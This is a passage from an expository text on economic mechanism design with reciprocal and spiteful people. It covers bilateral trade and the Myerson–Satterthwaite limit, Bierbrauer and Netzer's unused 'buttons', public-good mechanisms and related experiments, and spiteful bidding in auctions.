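Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the trade-off in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (2011). Before anyone knew the seller's cost, buyers could offer either a rigid contract with one price or a flexible one with a price range. The flexible contract allowed trade even if the cost turned out to be high, so selfish people should have preferred it. But sellers seldom shaded under rigid contracts and did so considerably more under flexible ones. The experimenters suggest that competition at signing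 makes the terms seem legitimate, so people later take offence mainly at what happens within those terms. This agrees with Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder's finding that sellers destroy less of a buyer's money when an auction has set the price.

### When the threat of revenge protects an investor

Removing the means of revenge can also remove an investor's only protection. Dufwenberg and colleagues' artist, who spends $2,000 worth of time on a portrait worth $8,000 to the client, is an example. If he offers her x dollars, burning the portrait costs her x and costs him 8,000 − x. A fully aggrieved artist burns it if

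x / (8,000 − x) < ψ

With a ψ of 1/3, she would burn it if offered less than $2,000. A client who knows this offers at least $2,000, which is just enough to make the commission worth accepting. With a ψ of 0.25, he could offer as little as $1,600 without her burning it, so she would turn the commission down. Many people in the bargaining experiments showed a willingness to pay for revenge close to what she needs, and it would be more than enough if the work took less of her time.

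The tutor cannot take back the lessons and so has no such protection. Dufwenberg and colleagues predicted that the wish for revenge would reduce the hold-up problem only when the investor controls what the investment produces. They compared games that gave control to different sides, and the results supported the prediction.

A contract that made the client the owner of the canvas from the start would protect him from the artist's anger. But it would also put the artist in the tutor's position, so she would have good reason not to start the painting.

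## When the designer knows how strongly people reciprocate

Mechanisms with the insurance property make reciprocal people act as if they were selfish, so they have the same limits as mechanisms for selfish people, such as needing a subsidy in a sale between strangers. But Bierbrauer and Netzer also proved that a designer who knows how strongly both sides reciprocate can get every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

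### The limit on selfish traders

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one good. Each of them privately knows what the good is worth to him or her. The two valuations are independent, and the ranges they could come from overlap, so neither side can be sure that trade is worthwhile. The theorem says that no mechanism for selfish players can meet all of these requirements:

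- They trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- Each is willing to take part after learning his or her own valuation.
- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for valuations that can lie anywhere in a range. If only a few values are possible, whether the result holds depends on the numbers. In the earlier sale, the buyer values the good at 20 or 100 and the seller's cost is 0 or 80, with each equally likely. A buyer with a valuation of 20 trades half the time and must expect a gain of at least 0. A buyer with a valuation of 100 could imitate a buyer with a valuation of 20 and gain an extra 80 whenever he traded, so he must expect at least 40 from reporting honestly. By the same argument, a seller with a cost of 0 must expect at least 40. Averaged over types, the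 buyer and seller must each expect at least 20, or 40 together. But the gains from trade average only 35 (20, 100, 20 and 0 in the four possible cases). The shortfall of 5 is the subsidy that the earlier mechanisms needed.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the most efficient mechanism that satisfies the other requirements, as *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) recounts. In the example, the traders can capture 33⅓ of the 35 if they trade only five times in six when the gain is 20. The loss can be larger in other cases, but according to *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025), the full gains from trade are never more than 3.15 times what the best such mechanism achieves.

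The theorem depends on incentive compatibility being necessary, meaning that no mechanism can produce an outcome if selfish players would gain by misreporting. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) points this out and extends the impossibility, for full implementation, to theories in which players need not predict each other correctly. Bierbrauer and Netzer still assume that players predict each other correctly, but change what the players want.

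### A button that nobody presses

Suppose the designer wants the buyer and seller to split the gains equally. The price is then 10, 50 or 90, depending on their reports. A selfish buyer with a valuation of 100 will lie, because he expects to gain 45 by claiming a valuation of 20 and only 30 by reporting honestly.

One might hope that a reciprocal buyer would be honest out of gratitude to an honest seller. To see whether he has anything to be grateful for, we need to know how kind honesty is. These are the average payoffs when the seller is honest and the buyer follows one of three plans:

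| Buyer's plan | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always claim 20** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| **Tell the truth** | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| **Always claim 100** | −10 | 30 | 20 |

The seller's equitable payoff is 17.5, halfway between 5 and 30. An honest buyer gives her that amount, so his honesty counts as neutral, as does hers. Because he has no kindness to return, he lies to maximize his own money, however strongly he reciprocates.

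Suppose the designer now gives each player a button that takes 20 from the other. The buyer can hurt the seller most by claiming 20 every time and pressing the button, which leaves her with −15. Her equitable payoff falls to 7.5, halfway between −15 and 30. An honest buyer who doesn't press the button still gives her 17.5, so his kindness is now 10. The seller is just as kind to him when she doesn't press hers.

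Suppose both players' weight on reciprocity, y, is 0.1. The buyer's weight on the seller's payoff is 0.1 × 10 = 1. He cares as much about her money as about his own, so he wants the largest total. Honesty gives a total of 35, while always claiming 20 gives 30. The same holds for the seller. Both report honestly, neither presses the button, and they make every worthwhile trade with no subsidy. Both are willing to take part because each expects at least 5.

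In general, if honesty without the button has kindness k, the button has to take

2 × (1/y − k)

from the other player, where y is that other player's weight on reciprocity. If k is already above 1/y, the amount is negative, and pressing the button gives money away. Leaving such a button alone makes honesty look less kind.

Bierbrauer and Netzer also describe a version in which the buttons look like ordinary reports. The buyer can claim a valuation below 20, which everyone knows to be an impossible value, and get a further discount. The seller can claim an impossibly high cost and get a higher price.

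### Why asking for the truth is no longer enough

Designers usually rely on the revelation principle, which holds that if any mechanism can produce an outcome in equilibrium, so can one in which players simply report their private information and have a reason to be honest. The simpler mechanism does for each player what he would have done in the original one. The designer can drop messages that nobody sent in the original, because this only removes deviations that selfish players did not want to use.

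If the designer removes the buttons, the players lie again, even though they never used them, because the kindness of honest play depended on the buttons being available. The revelation principle therefore fails for people who care about intentions, and a designer who considers only direct questions will wrongly conclude that an equal split is impossible.

Bierbrauer and Netzer prove a weaker version of the revelation principle. If some mechanism achieves an outcome, so does one that asks people for their private information, makes honesty an equilibrium, and keeps the original mechanism's unused messages as extra options. Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein introduced mechanisms of this form in 1990 to study when an outcome can be the only equilibrium.

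### The conditions

The possibility theorem covers two players with independent private information and payoffs that are additive in money. The outcome must be efficient in every case, and the payments must balance. Both players must have a positive y, which the designer and the players know. The last condition involves a cap κ̄ on how much kindness or unkindness a player can feel:

1/y ≤ κ̄ − Δ

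Δ is the largest change that the other player's report can make to an honest player's expected payoff. In the example, an honest buyer expects 30 if the seller reports a cost of 0 and 5 if she reports 80, so Δ is 25. If y is 0.1, the cap must be at least 35.

If feelings have no cap, the condition is unnecessary and any positive y is enough, even with more than two players. The theorem is least believable in this case. With y at 0.001, each button in the example would have to take 2,000 from the other player, in a sale where the gains never exceed 100. Two people who hardly care how others treat them would then act entirely for the common good because neither had taken the other's money.

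The theorem is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, because an equal split would still be impossible among selfish players, who would misreport and press the buttons. Bierbrauer and Netzer show that the theorem also holds when participation is voluntary and players can veto the whole arrangement, provided that Δ includes the harm a veto could do. Players won't use the veto, for the same reason that they leave the buttons alone.

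### Kindness does the work

The construction depends on people rewarding kindness. The buttons let players be unkind, but in the intended equilibrium nobody is unkind and nobody retaliates. The construction would fail for players like those in Fehr and colleagues' model of the arbitration mechanism, who never reward kindness. The best a designer can do with such players is keep the weight each puts on the other's payoff at zero.

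It also requires a lot of kindness. A weight of 1 means giving up a full unit so that the other person gains one. In the experiment with managers and workers, a worker who rewarded a manager paid only a quarter of a unit for each unit the manager gained.

A designer might also care about good feelings for their own sake, as Rabin thought economists should. In Bierbrauer and Netzer's model, under the conditions above, the designer can raise both players' kindness to the cap, if there is one, and still get the efficient outcome. The designer does this with buttons that may take more from the victim than they give to the person who presses. Not pressing such a button can look very kind even if pressing it isn't very tempting. The same method works for mechanisms with the insurance property, where kindness would otherwise be zero.

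### Misjudging the players

With the buttons set at 20, a buyer with a y of 0.1 is indifferent about pressing his button, because he values the 20 he would gain as much as the 20 the seller would lose. If his y is really 0.09, his weight on her payoff is 0.9, so he counts her loss as only 18 and presses. An honest report with the button pressed leaves her 10 below her equitable payoff. A seller who expects this will want to hurt him, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

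Mistakes in the other direction do less damage. The buyer stays honest until his y reaches 0.22. Beyond that, a buyer whose valuation is 20 claims it is 100 to enrich the seller, giving up 55 so that she gains 25. Too much concern for others can therefore be as disruptive as too little. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) shows that when players act to benefit one another and may rank the alternatives in any strict order, the only efficient goals a mechanism can implement are dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences decide the outcome.

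A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people reciprocate weakly and make the buttons large. If feelings have a cap, Bierbrauer and Netzer show that the designer needs to know only a lower limit for y that satisfies the condition above. He sets the kindness of honesty at the cap, so that more generosity brings no more satisfaction, and again uses buttons that give the presser less than they take from the victim. The payments may then fail to balance if somebody presses a button.

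No adjustment of this kind works if each player might be selfish and the outcome must not depend on who is. Only incentive-compatible outcomes are then possible, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies again. The designer can still get close to efficiency by letting selfish players take the better terms openly. Reciprocal players then look kind because they decline terms that a few others accept. In the example, this arrangement yields average gains of 33.75 if 10 percent of players are selfish. Above about 13 percent, it yields less than the 33⅓ that purely selfish traders could achieve. This comparison assumes that everyone knows the percentage and that all reciprocal players share the same y, though the bargaining experiments found large differences between people.

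### Bad equilibria and ignored buttons

The theorem guarantees only partial implementation. With the buttons at 20 and y at 0.1, the honest equilibrium exists alongside another in which the buyer always claims 20, the seller always claims 80, and both press their buttons. They never trade and the two payments cancel, so both end up with nothing.

Given the seller's behaviour, the buyer would get 5 and she would get 25 if he reported honestly and pressed his button. Claiming 20 every time costs him that 5 but deprives her of 25, so he pays 0.2 for each unit she loses. He thinks she is treating him so badly that he would pay up to 4.75 per unit. She reasons in the same way about him, so this is an equilibrium. The same y makes the players generous in one equilibrium and vindictive in the other, and the mechanism does not help them choose between the two. Bierbrauer and Netzer leave open which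 outcomes a mechanism can guarantee as the only equilibrium.

It is also unclear whether an option that nobody uses can make people feel kindly treated. Ultimatum games in which the proposer's alternatives varied give some evidence that it can, but they did not test whether people feel grateful to a stranger for not using an option that a designer added to produce that gratitude.

Bierbrauer and Netzer present the buttons mainly as a way to find the limits of what is possible, and suggest more natural counterparts. A contract may leave out a clause against some kind of misbehaviour, so that a partner shows goodwill by not exploiting the gap. A committee member with a veto can choose not to use it against a majority proposal he dislikes. The decision is the same as under simple majority voting, but the other members have a reason to appreciate his restraint.

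### When only one side reciprocates

The buttons work only with two reciprocal players. In many relationships, such as between a firm and its worker, it is more realistic to assume that one side cares only about money. Netzer and Schmutzler (2013) studied this case in *Explaining Gift-Exchange*, using intention-based preferences like Rabin's.

If a high wage raises profits, a selfish firm would pay it anyway, so the worker has no reason to see it as a kindness. This undermines the popular idea that a firm can pay more than it has to, the grateful worker will put in more effort, and both will be better off. In the paper's simplest game, which tests this idea with a wage that is a pure gift, the firm pays nothing extra and the worker makes no extra effort.

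A second game shows how a high wage can arise without kindness. A project is worth 5 to the firm if it succeeds. The firm offers a bonus w for success, and the worker chooses the probability of success, e, at a cost of e². The firm earns e(5 − w) and the worker earns ew − e². If both are selfish, the firm offers 2 and the worker makes success certain, so the firm earns 3 and the worker earns 1.

Now let the worker's y be 1. In one equilibrium, she makes success certain if the bonus is at least 3.5 and does nothing otherwise. The firm offers 3.5, so it earns 1.5 and she earns 2.5. She considers the offer unkind, even though the outcome looks like a generous wage repaid with hard work. Given how she responds, the firm could have given her anything from 2.5 to 4 without waste, so her equitable payoff is 3.25 and the offer falls short by 0.75. She would like to hurt the firm, and works only because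 losing the bonus would cost her too much. The firm pays the extra 1.5 because she would otherwise retaliate.

Netzer and Schmutzler prove that neither player is ever kind in equilibrium, and that both are strictly unkind unless their interests coincide or they have no real choice. When interests conflict, the selfish player picks the option that is best for himself, which is the worst efficient option for the other player. She sees this as unkind and responds unkindly. The result covers two-player games with any finite number of stages, as long as players observe each other's earlier moves and there are no chance moves.

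They also prove that in two-stage games where the selfish player moves first and a higher response doesn't hurt him, he never earns more than he would against a selfish opponent. The reciprocal player can gain, as the worker did. Efficiency can also improve. If the project is worth 3, a selfish worker succeeds three times in four, while a worker with a y above about 2.4 can be in an equilibrium where she always succeeds.

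The conclusion depends on what the worker considers fair. If she compared her wage with the going rate rather than with everything the firm could have paid, any wage above that rate would look like a gift, and the firm might profit from her gratitude. Netzer and Schmutzler suggest that gift-giving appears in laboratories partly because the students playing employers have social preferences of their own. They cite several field studies in which workers' resentment held up better over time than their gratitude.

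The button mechanism is a poor fit for a contract between a company and someone who reciprocates, because a profit-maximizing company would press its button and the other side would know that.

### Making use of differences in spite

*Efficient incentives with social preferences* (Daske and March, 2024) also gets around the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit, but its result requires at least three people and makes use of what the designer doesn't know. In the model, each person puts fixed, private weights on the others' payoffs, positive for altruism and negative for spite. Unused options don't affect these preferences, so the revelation principle holds.

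Their idea is to sell people the chance to act on their feelings. Suppose two players are each equally likely to be selfish or to subtract 0.3 times the other's payoff from their own. Neither cares about the money of a third person, who will pay or collect whatever is needed to balance the budget. The two players report their attitudes and receive these payments, with the row player listed first:

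| | Other reports "selfish" | Other reports "spiteful" |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports "selfish"** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Reports "spiteful"** | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

A selfish player expects 0.5 from honesty and −0.5 from lying. An honest spiteful player loses 0.5 on average, but he values the other player's loss of 2.5 at 0.75, so his net gain is 0.25. If he lied, he would have a net loss of 0.25. Both types therefore do best by being honest, and both gain from playing. The third person breaks even on average and can charge each player a small fee, so all three gain.

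Multiplying every payment by the same number multiplies the gains. Daske and March combine such payments with a version of the expected externality mechanism, and make them large enough to persuade everyone to take part. They prove that any group of three or more can then solve any allocation problem with the largest possible total of material payoffs, a balanced budget and voluntary participation. If no one's weight on another's payoff exceeds 1/3 in a group of three, or a smaller limit in larger groups, it is also impossible to make anyone happier without making someone else less happy. In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) instead require a mechanism for selling an item to be immune to spite, and find that an efficient mechanism meeting this requirement would never sell the item.

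The method cannot help when only two people trade. With a balanced budget, any money one player gains is money the other loses, and each values his own money more than the other's. Every type would therefore have to expect to gain money, which is impossible. The method also fails if everyone's attitudes are known, because it relies on each player being uncertain about the others.

A designer who knows people's attitudes can use threats instead. Suppose a man gives a weight of 0.2 to his friend's payoff and 0.1 to his neighbour's. If he refuses to take part, the friend must pay the neighbour 1,000. Refusing is then as bad for him as losing 100 of his own money. With large enough payments, such rules could get anyone who likes some members of the group better than others to take part in any mechanism. Daske and March object that the designer would need the power to impose these rules. If the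 friend had to agree to them beforehand, he might well refuse.

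## Paying for public goods when truthful reports look selfish

Two neighbours are thinking of lighting the lane they share. The lights would cost 8 and would be a public good, meaning that both neighbours could use them whether or not they had paid. Each neighbour knows only their own value for the lights, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so the lights are worth buying unless both values are 2. If each had to pay whatever they claimed the lights were worth, both would be tempted to claim little and leave most of the bill to the other.

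Kozlovskaya and Nicolò's *Public Good Provision Mechanisms and Reciprocity* (2019) shows that a standard solution to this problem can fail when the two people are reciprocal. The paper uses general formulas, and the neighbours' numbers satisfy its assumptions.

### What each neighbour pays

In the pivot mechanism, the neighbours report their valuations at the same time and buy the lights if the reports add up to at least the cost. To find what someone pays, replace that person's report with the lowest possible valuation. If they would still buy the lights, the person pays that lowest valuation. If they buy only because of the person's actual report, he or she pays the cost minus the other's reported valuation. In symbols, player i pays

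θ_L·q(θ_L, θ_j) + [q(θ_i, θ_j) − q(θ_L, θ_j)]·(c − θ_j)

where θ_i and θ_j are the reports, θ_L is the lowest valuation, c is the cost, and q is 1 if they buy and 0 if they don't. For the neighbours this gives:

| | She reports 2 | She reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **He reports 2** | no lights, no payments | he pays 2, she pays 6 |
| **He reports 10** | he pays 6, she pays 2 | each pays 2 |

A selfish person cannot gain by lying. Say he values the lights at 10 but reports 2. If she also reports 2, they don't buy the lights and he misses a gain of 4. If she reports 10, he pays 2 whatever he says. Exaggerating doesn't help him either, since he might pay 6 for lights worth 2 to him. A mechanism like this one, where honesty is a best choice whatever the other person reports, is called strategy-proof.

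When both report 10, they pay only 4 between them, and somebody else has to cover the rest. But Kozlovskaya and Nicolò note that the pivot mechanism has the smallest deficit of any strategy-proof mechanism that is efficient and voluntary.

His report does affect her, though. If she values the lights at 10, she pays 6 when he reports 2 but only 2 when he reports 10. The mechanism therefore lacks the insurance property, and he can use his report to hurt her.

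### Why honesty counts as unkind

Kozlovskaya and Nicolò use Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of kindness. Suppose she is honest. These are the average payoffs from three plans he could follow:

| His plan | He gets | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Always report 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **Tell the truth** | 3 | 3 |
| **Always report 10** | 2 | 4 |

Always reporting 2 is wasteful, because honesty is at least as good for both of them whatever she does, and sometimes better, so it doesn't count towards her equitable payoff. The remaining plans give her payoffs of 3 and 4, so her equitable payoff is the midpoint, 3.5. Honesty is the best plan for him but gives her only 3, so it is unkind by 0.5.

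She can retaliate by always reporting 2. This lowers her own payoff from 3 to 2 and his from 3 to 2, so she pays 1 for each unit she destroys. If Y is her sensitivity to kindness, she is willing to pay 0.5Y, so she understates when Y is above 2. With θ_H for the high valuation, the general condition is

Y > 8(θ_H + θ_L − c) / (c − 2θ_L)²

Honest reporting stops being an equilibrium if either neighbour's Y exceeds this threshold.

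The threshold depends heavily on the project's cost. If the lights cost 11 instead of 8, they are barely worth buying when one neighbour values them at 10 and the other at 2. By understating, she then loses only about 0.14 for each unit he loses, and the threshold falls to 0.16.

People probably don't resent an honest report this much, since few buyers in the Cologne trade experiment hurt an honest seller even when doing so cost almost nothing. Kozlovskaya and Nicolò suggest that the difficulty extends to all strategy-proof mechanisms, but it can't arise in those with the insurance property.

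Mutual understatement becomes an equilibrium at a lower level of reciprocity. Suppose both neighbours always report 2, so they never buy the lights and both get 0. Each could have given the other between 2 and 4 without waste, so each considers the other unkind by 3. If either switched to honesty, both would get 2, but someone with a Y above 1/3 would give up his own 2 to deny the other hers. For Y between 1/3 and 2, honesty and mutual understatement are both equilibria.

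### Asking one neighbour first

Kozlovskaya and Nicolò's remedy keeps the payments but takes the reports in turn, so that the second person hears the first person's report before making their own. This avoids the subsidies that other remedies may need.

If he reports 10, she can answer 2 and leave him paying 6 instead of 2. Honest reporting gives up the protection he would get from always reporting 2. In the model, this changes which of his plans count as wasteful. If she answered a report of 2 with 10 and a report of 10 with 2, he would average 4 by always reporting 2 but only 2 by telling the truth. Always reporting 2 is therefore no longer worse in every case, so it has to count when she works out her equitable payoff. Her possible payoffs now run from 2 to 4, with a midpoint of 3. An honest first player gives her 3, so she has nothing to resent. By a similar argument, he has nothing to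 resent in her honesty, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium for every value of Y.

The fix depends on the second player being able to answer the first player's report of 2 with a report of 10, regardless of what the lights are worth to her. Nobody expects her to do this, but because she could, his honest report counts as neutral rather than selfish.

It also depends on equal odds. Kozlovskaya and Nicolò acknowledge that they need symmetric valuations for the midpoint to be a sensible neutral point. Suppose each neighbour has only a one in four chance of valuing the lights at 10. An honest first player then gives the second 1.25 on average, which is below the midpoint of 1.5, so his honesty again counts as unkind. Revenge now costs her nothing, because once he has reported 10, she pays 2 whether she reports 2 or 10, but he pays 4 more if she reports 2. Even the slightest resentment would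 make her understate. When both had to report at once, she risked losing the lights by understating, because he might have reported 2 as well. Asking in turn removes that risk, so it could backfire with people who are simply spiteful.

Sequential reporting also removes only some of the distrust. Kozlovskaya and Nicolò prove that it is no longer an equilibrium for him always to report 2 and for her to answer every report with 2. If he reported 10, she would have to conclude that he wasn't always understating, and she would answer honestly. But once Y reaches 0.5, their formulas still allow an equilibrium in which she answers a 2 with a 2 and would answer a 10 honestly. He knows that he would gain 3 by reporting honestly, but he still reports 2 because honesty would also gain her 2, and he resents her plan too much to let her have that.

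The analysis covers only two people. In a larger group, each person would need a belief about what every other person thinks of everyone else's plans, and Kozlovskaya and Nicolò doubt that people can keep track of so much. They did not test either version in the laboratory. Attiyeh and colleagues found in 2000 that participants in a pivot mechanism often misreported their valuations, but the cause could have been confusion rather than resentment, since many lies cost little or nothing.

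### Withholding money when contributing pays

*The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) uses a simpler experiment, without reports or fines, to separate hurting others from saving one's own money. Seven students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan each had 10 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a public good. In one game, each contributed token returned 0.7 of a token to every member of the group, including the contributor, so a selfish person would contribute nothing. In the other, it returned about 1.43 tokens to each member, so a selfish person would contribute everything. Each group played both games for ten rounds.

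In the high-return game, a student who kept a token gave up 0.43 and cost the other six 8.57 between them, or 0.05 per unit destroyed. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, later repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai and compared them with 56 of the Japanese students. The average mistakes, from a selfish person's point of view, were as follows:

| Tokens out of 10 | Low-return game first | High-return game first |
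|---|---|---|
| **Japan: contributed at the low return** | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| **Japan: withheld at the high return** | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| **China: contributed at the low return** | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| **China: withheld at the high return** | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Saijo and Nakamura interpreted the withholding as spite. Someone who wants to finish ahead of the rest of the group should contribute nothing whether the return is low or high, while someone who wants to earn the most money should contribute everything when the return is high. According to their questionnaires, more than half of the Chinese students noticed this conflict but chose the money.

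Careless mistakes may explain part of the Japanese pattern. In the payoff tables used in Shanghai, a student lost about 5 points by wrongly withholding a token when the return was high, and 9 by wrongly contributing one when it was low. If the Japanese students had the same tables, each mistake lost them fewer points in the high-return game, where they made more mistakes.

Other evidence on national differences is mixed. A repeat of the experiment in Canada found no spite. Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, ran a related game in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. Participants in groups of four chose contributions for ten rates of return at once, and a die roll determined which rate counted. Behaviour differed little between countries, and the Japanese participants did not stand out as spiteful.

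### Punishing people who stay out

In the games so far, people had to take part. Cason, Saijo and Yamato (2000), in *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, let players opt out. They recruited 60 students from two universities in Japan and 40 from two in the United States. Everyone played 15 paid rounds and never met the same partner twice.

In each round, two people, each with 24 units, first decided whether to join in funding a public good. They learned each other's decision, and then those who had joined chose how much to contribute. A person who stayed out contributed nothing but still benefited from the good.

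If both join, selfish players each contribute 8 and earn 7,345 points. If only one joins, she does best by contributing 11, which gives her 2,658 points and the other player 8,278. If neither joins, each gets 706. Each player therefore earns more by doing the opposite of what the other does. With partners changing every round, the natural prediction is that selfish players each join 68 percent of the time.

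A lone participant can punish the person who stayed out by contributing less. If she contributes 7 instead of 11, she loses 448 and he loses 4,260, so she gives up about 0.11 for every 1 he loses. Japanese participants did this more often than Americans. When the partner had stayed out, only 32 percent of Japanese contributions were exactly 11, compared with 63 percent in the United States, and the Japanese average was about two units lower.

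The punishment changed what it was worth to stay out. These are the predicted payoffs and the average payoffs in the first five rounds:

| | Partner joins | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction: join** | 7,345 | 2,658 |
| **Prediction: stay out** | 8,278 | 706 |
| **Japan: join** | 6,570 | 2,049 |
| **Japan: stay out** | 4,795 | 706 |
| **United States: join** | 7,167 | 2,400 |
| **United States: stay out** | 7,279 | 706 |

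In Japan, joining now paid better whatever the partner did. In the United States, staying out still paid slightly better if the partner joined. Participation started at similar levels in the two countries, but over all 15 rounds Japanese students joined 80 percent of the time and Americans 69 percent. In the last five rounds, Japanese pairs also earned a significantly larger share of the available money. *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, by Cason, Saijo and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which free-riding also declined over time, and attributes the decline to spite rather than kindness.

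Cason and colleagues use "spite" to mean a response to the partner's refusal to join, and their data support this reading over a fixed wish to hurt people. When both had joined, contributing 7 instead of 8 lowered a participant's own payoff by only 5 points and the partner's by 819, so a spiteful person could have hurt the partner at an even smaller sacrifice. Yet contributions in that case stayed fairly close to 8 in both countries.

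Inequity aversion is harder to rule out. Someone who stays out earns far more than a lone participant, who can narrow the gap by contributing less. Cason and colleagues calculate that the distribution of envy weights Fehr and Schmidt proposed would lead to an average contribution of 6.4, with 30 percent of people contributing 11. The Japanese choices were quite close to this prediction. Inequity aversion doesn't explain why the Americans behaved differently, unless they were less envious.

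Participants never met again, so a punisher paid the cost and later partners got the benefit. A selfish person would have left the punishing to others.

### Making it profitable to reject a low contribution

A designer can avoid relying on such sacrifices by making the punishment profitable. Masuda, Okano and Saijo (2013), in *The Minimum Approval Mechanism Implements the Efficient Public Good Allocation*, do this for two people in a game where a selfish person would contribute nothing. Each person chooses a contribution, sees the other's, and then approves or rejects it. If both approve, the contributions stand. If either rejects, both contribute the smaller of the two amounts, and the person who offered more gets the difference back.

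Suppose each has 10 tokens, and each contributed token returns 0.7 to both. One person offers 10 and the other offers 8:

| | Offered 10 | Offered 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both approve** | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| **Either rejects** | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The person who offered 10 gains 0.6 by rejecting. The other ends up with 13.2 but would have had 14 by also offering 10. Offering everything is never worse than offering less, and it is better if the partner also offers more, so people who avoid weakly dominated strategies contribute everything.

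Subgame-perfect equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this result, because any pair of equal offers can be an equilibrium. If one person offers nothing, the other gains nothing by offering more. Masuda and colleagues therefore checked several other ways of reasoning, and found that full contribution also follows if people try to minimize their largest possible regret or expect their partner to choose at random.

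They did not design the mechanism for vengeful people, but it works well with them. In the second stage, an angry person and a selfish one would both reject a low offer. In the first stage, a person can hurt his partner by offering less, but both then contribute the same amount, so he loses 1 for every 1 the partner loses. Hardly anyone in the bargaining experiments was willing to pay that much for revenge.

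Masuda and colleagues tested the mechanism at Osaka University with 24 tokens per person and 19 rounds, each with a new partner. They compared it with a game without approval and with a harsher rule, under which a rejection cancels both contributions. Each version had 60 participants:

| | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| **No approval stage** | 10.2% |
| **Rejection cancels both contributions** | 28.4% |
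| **Rejection reduces both to the smaller contribution** | 94.9% |

The harsher rule did worse because rejecting a low offer is expensive. In the example with offers of 10 and 8, the person who offered 10 would lose 2.6 by rejecting, so the partner can safely offer a little less. This situation resembles the ultimatum game, where only a willingness to pay for revenge protects the responder. Under the minimum rule, contributions rose from 77 percent in the first round to 98 percent in the fifth, and both people contributed everything in 475 of 570 pairs.

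The mechanism doesn't solve the problem of the neighbours and their lights, since nobody has to report how much they want the good. Masuda and colleagues chose a game in which full contribution is known to be best for the pair. The result extends to people whose benefits from the good differ moderately, but unequal wealth is a bigger problem. Because a rejection reduces both contributions to the smaller one, a selfish rich person need never contribute more than a poor partner can afford. *Efficiency of the Minimum Approval Mechanism with heterogeneous players* (Bayle and Willinger, 2025) found that even small inequalities in endowments reduced contributions significantly, and by more than the theory predicted, though people still contributed more with the mechanism than without it. The paper also describes experiments by Yao and colleagues with three players, in which the mechanism worked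 well when approval had to be unanimous but not reliably when a majority was enough.

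## Auctions with spiteful bidders

Bidders in an auction can hurt each other by bidding more than the item is worth to them, whereas people in the public-good games could do so by holding money back. Suppose two collectors, a woman and a man, want the same clock, which is worth 40 to her and 100 to him. They submit sealed bids in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid what the clock is worth to them, he wins, pays 40 and gains 60. If she bids 90 instead, she still loses and pays nothing, but he pays 90 and gains only 10.

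In a second-price auction, a selfish bidder can do no better than bid their true valuation, because their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. But the loser's bid sets the winner's price, so the auction lacks the insurance property.

She takes a risk if she doesn't know his valuation. If he had bid only 70, her bid of 90 would have won, and she would have paid 70 for a clock worth 40 to her.

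### How much a spiteful bidder bids

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, and Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2007), worked out how much spiteful people bid when they know only their own valuations. With two bidders, each maximizes

U₁ = (1 − α)π₁ − απ₂

where α is now the weight on hurting the other bidder, not Fehr and Schmidt's envy weight. Morgan and colleagues write the formula with a weight of 1 on the bidder's own gain, which changes the scale but not the behaviour. This is fixed spite with ψ equal to α/(1 − α). An α of 0.2 means that a bidder would give up 0.25 to destroy one unit of the other's gain, which is also what a responder pays per unit when she refuses an offer of 20 percent.

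Suppose each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both bidders follow the same rule B(v), which rises with the valuation v. Consider a bidder who raises her bid slightly, as if her valuation were higher by a tiny amount d. This matters in two cases:

- With probability d, the rival's valuation lies in the tiny gap just above hers, and she now wins at a price of B(v). She gets (1 − α)(v − B(v)) from winning and no longer loses α(v − B(v)) from seeing him win. The total change is v − B(v).
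- With probability of about 1 − v, she still loses, and the rival pays more. If B′(v) is the slope of the bidding rule, his price rises by B′(v)·d, which is worth α·B′(v)·d to her.

In equilibrium the two effects cancel:

v − B(v) + α(1 − v)B′(v) = 0

A bidder with a valuation of 1 cannot have a stronger rival, so she bids 1. If the rule is a straight line through that point, it has the form B(v) = 1 − s(1 − v). Putting this into the equation gives 1 − s = αs, so s is 1/(1 + α) and

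B(v) = (v + α)/(1 + α)

In a first-price auction, the winner pays his or her own bid. The first effect is the same, but the second is different. With probability v she would have won anyway and now pays B′(v)·d more, which she minds with a weight of 1 − α:

v − B(v) − (1 − α)vB′(v) = 0

A straight line through zero solves this equation if

B(v) = v/(2 − α)

These are the bids of a selfish bidder and of one with an α of 0.2:

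| Valuation | Second-price, selfish | Second-price, spiteful | First-price, selfish | First-price, spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

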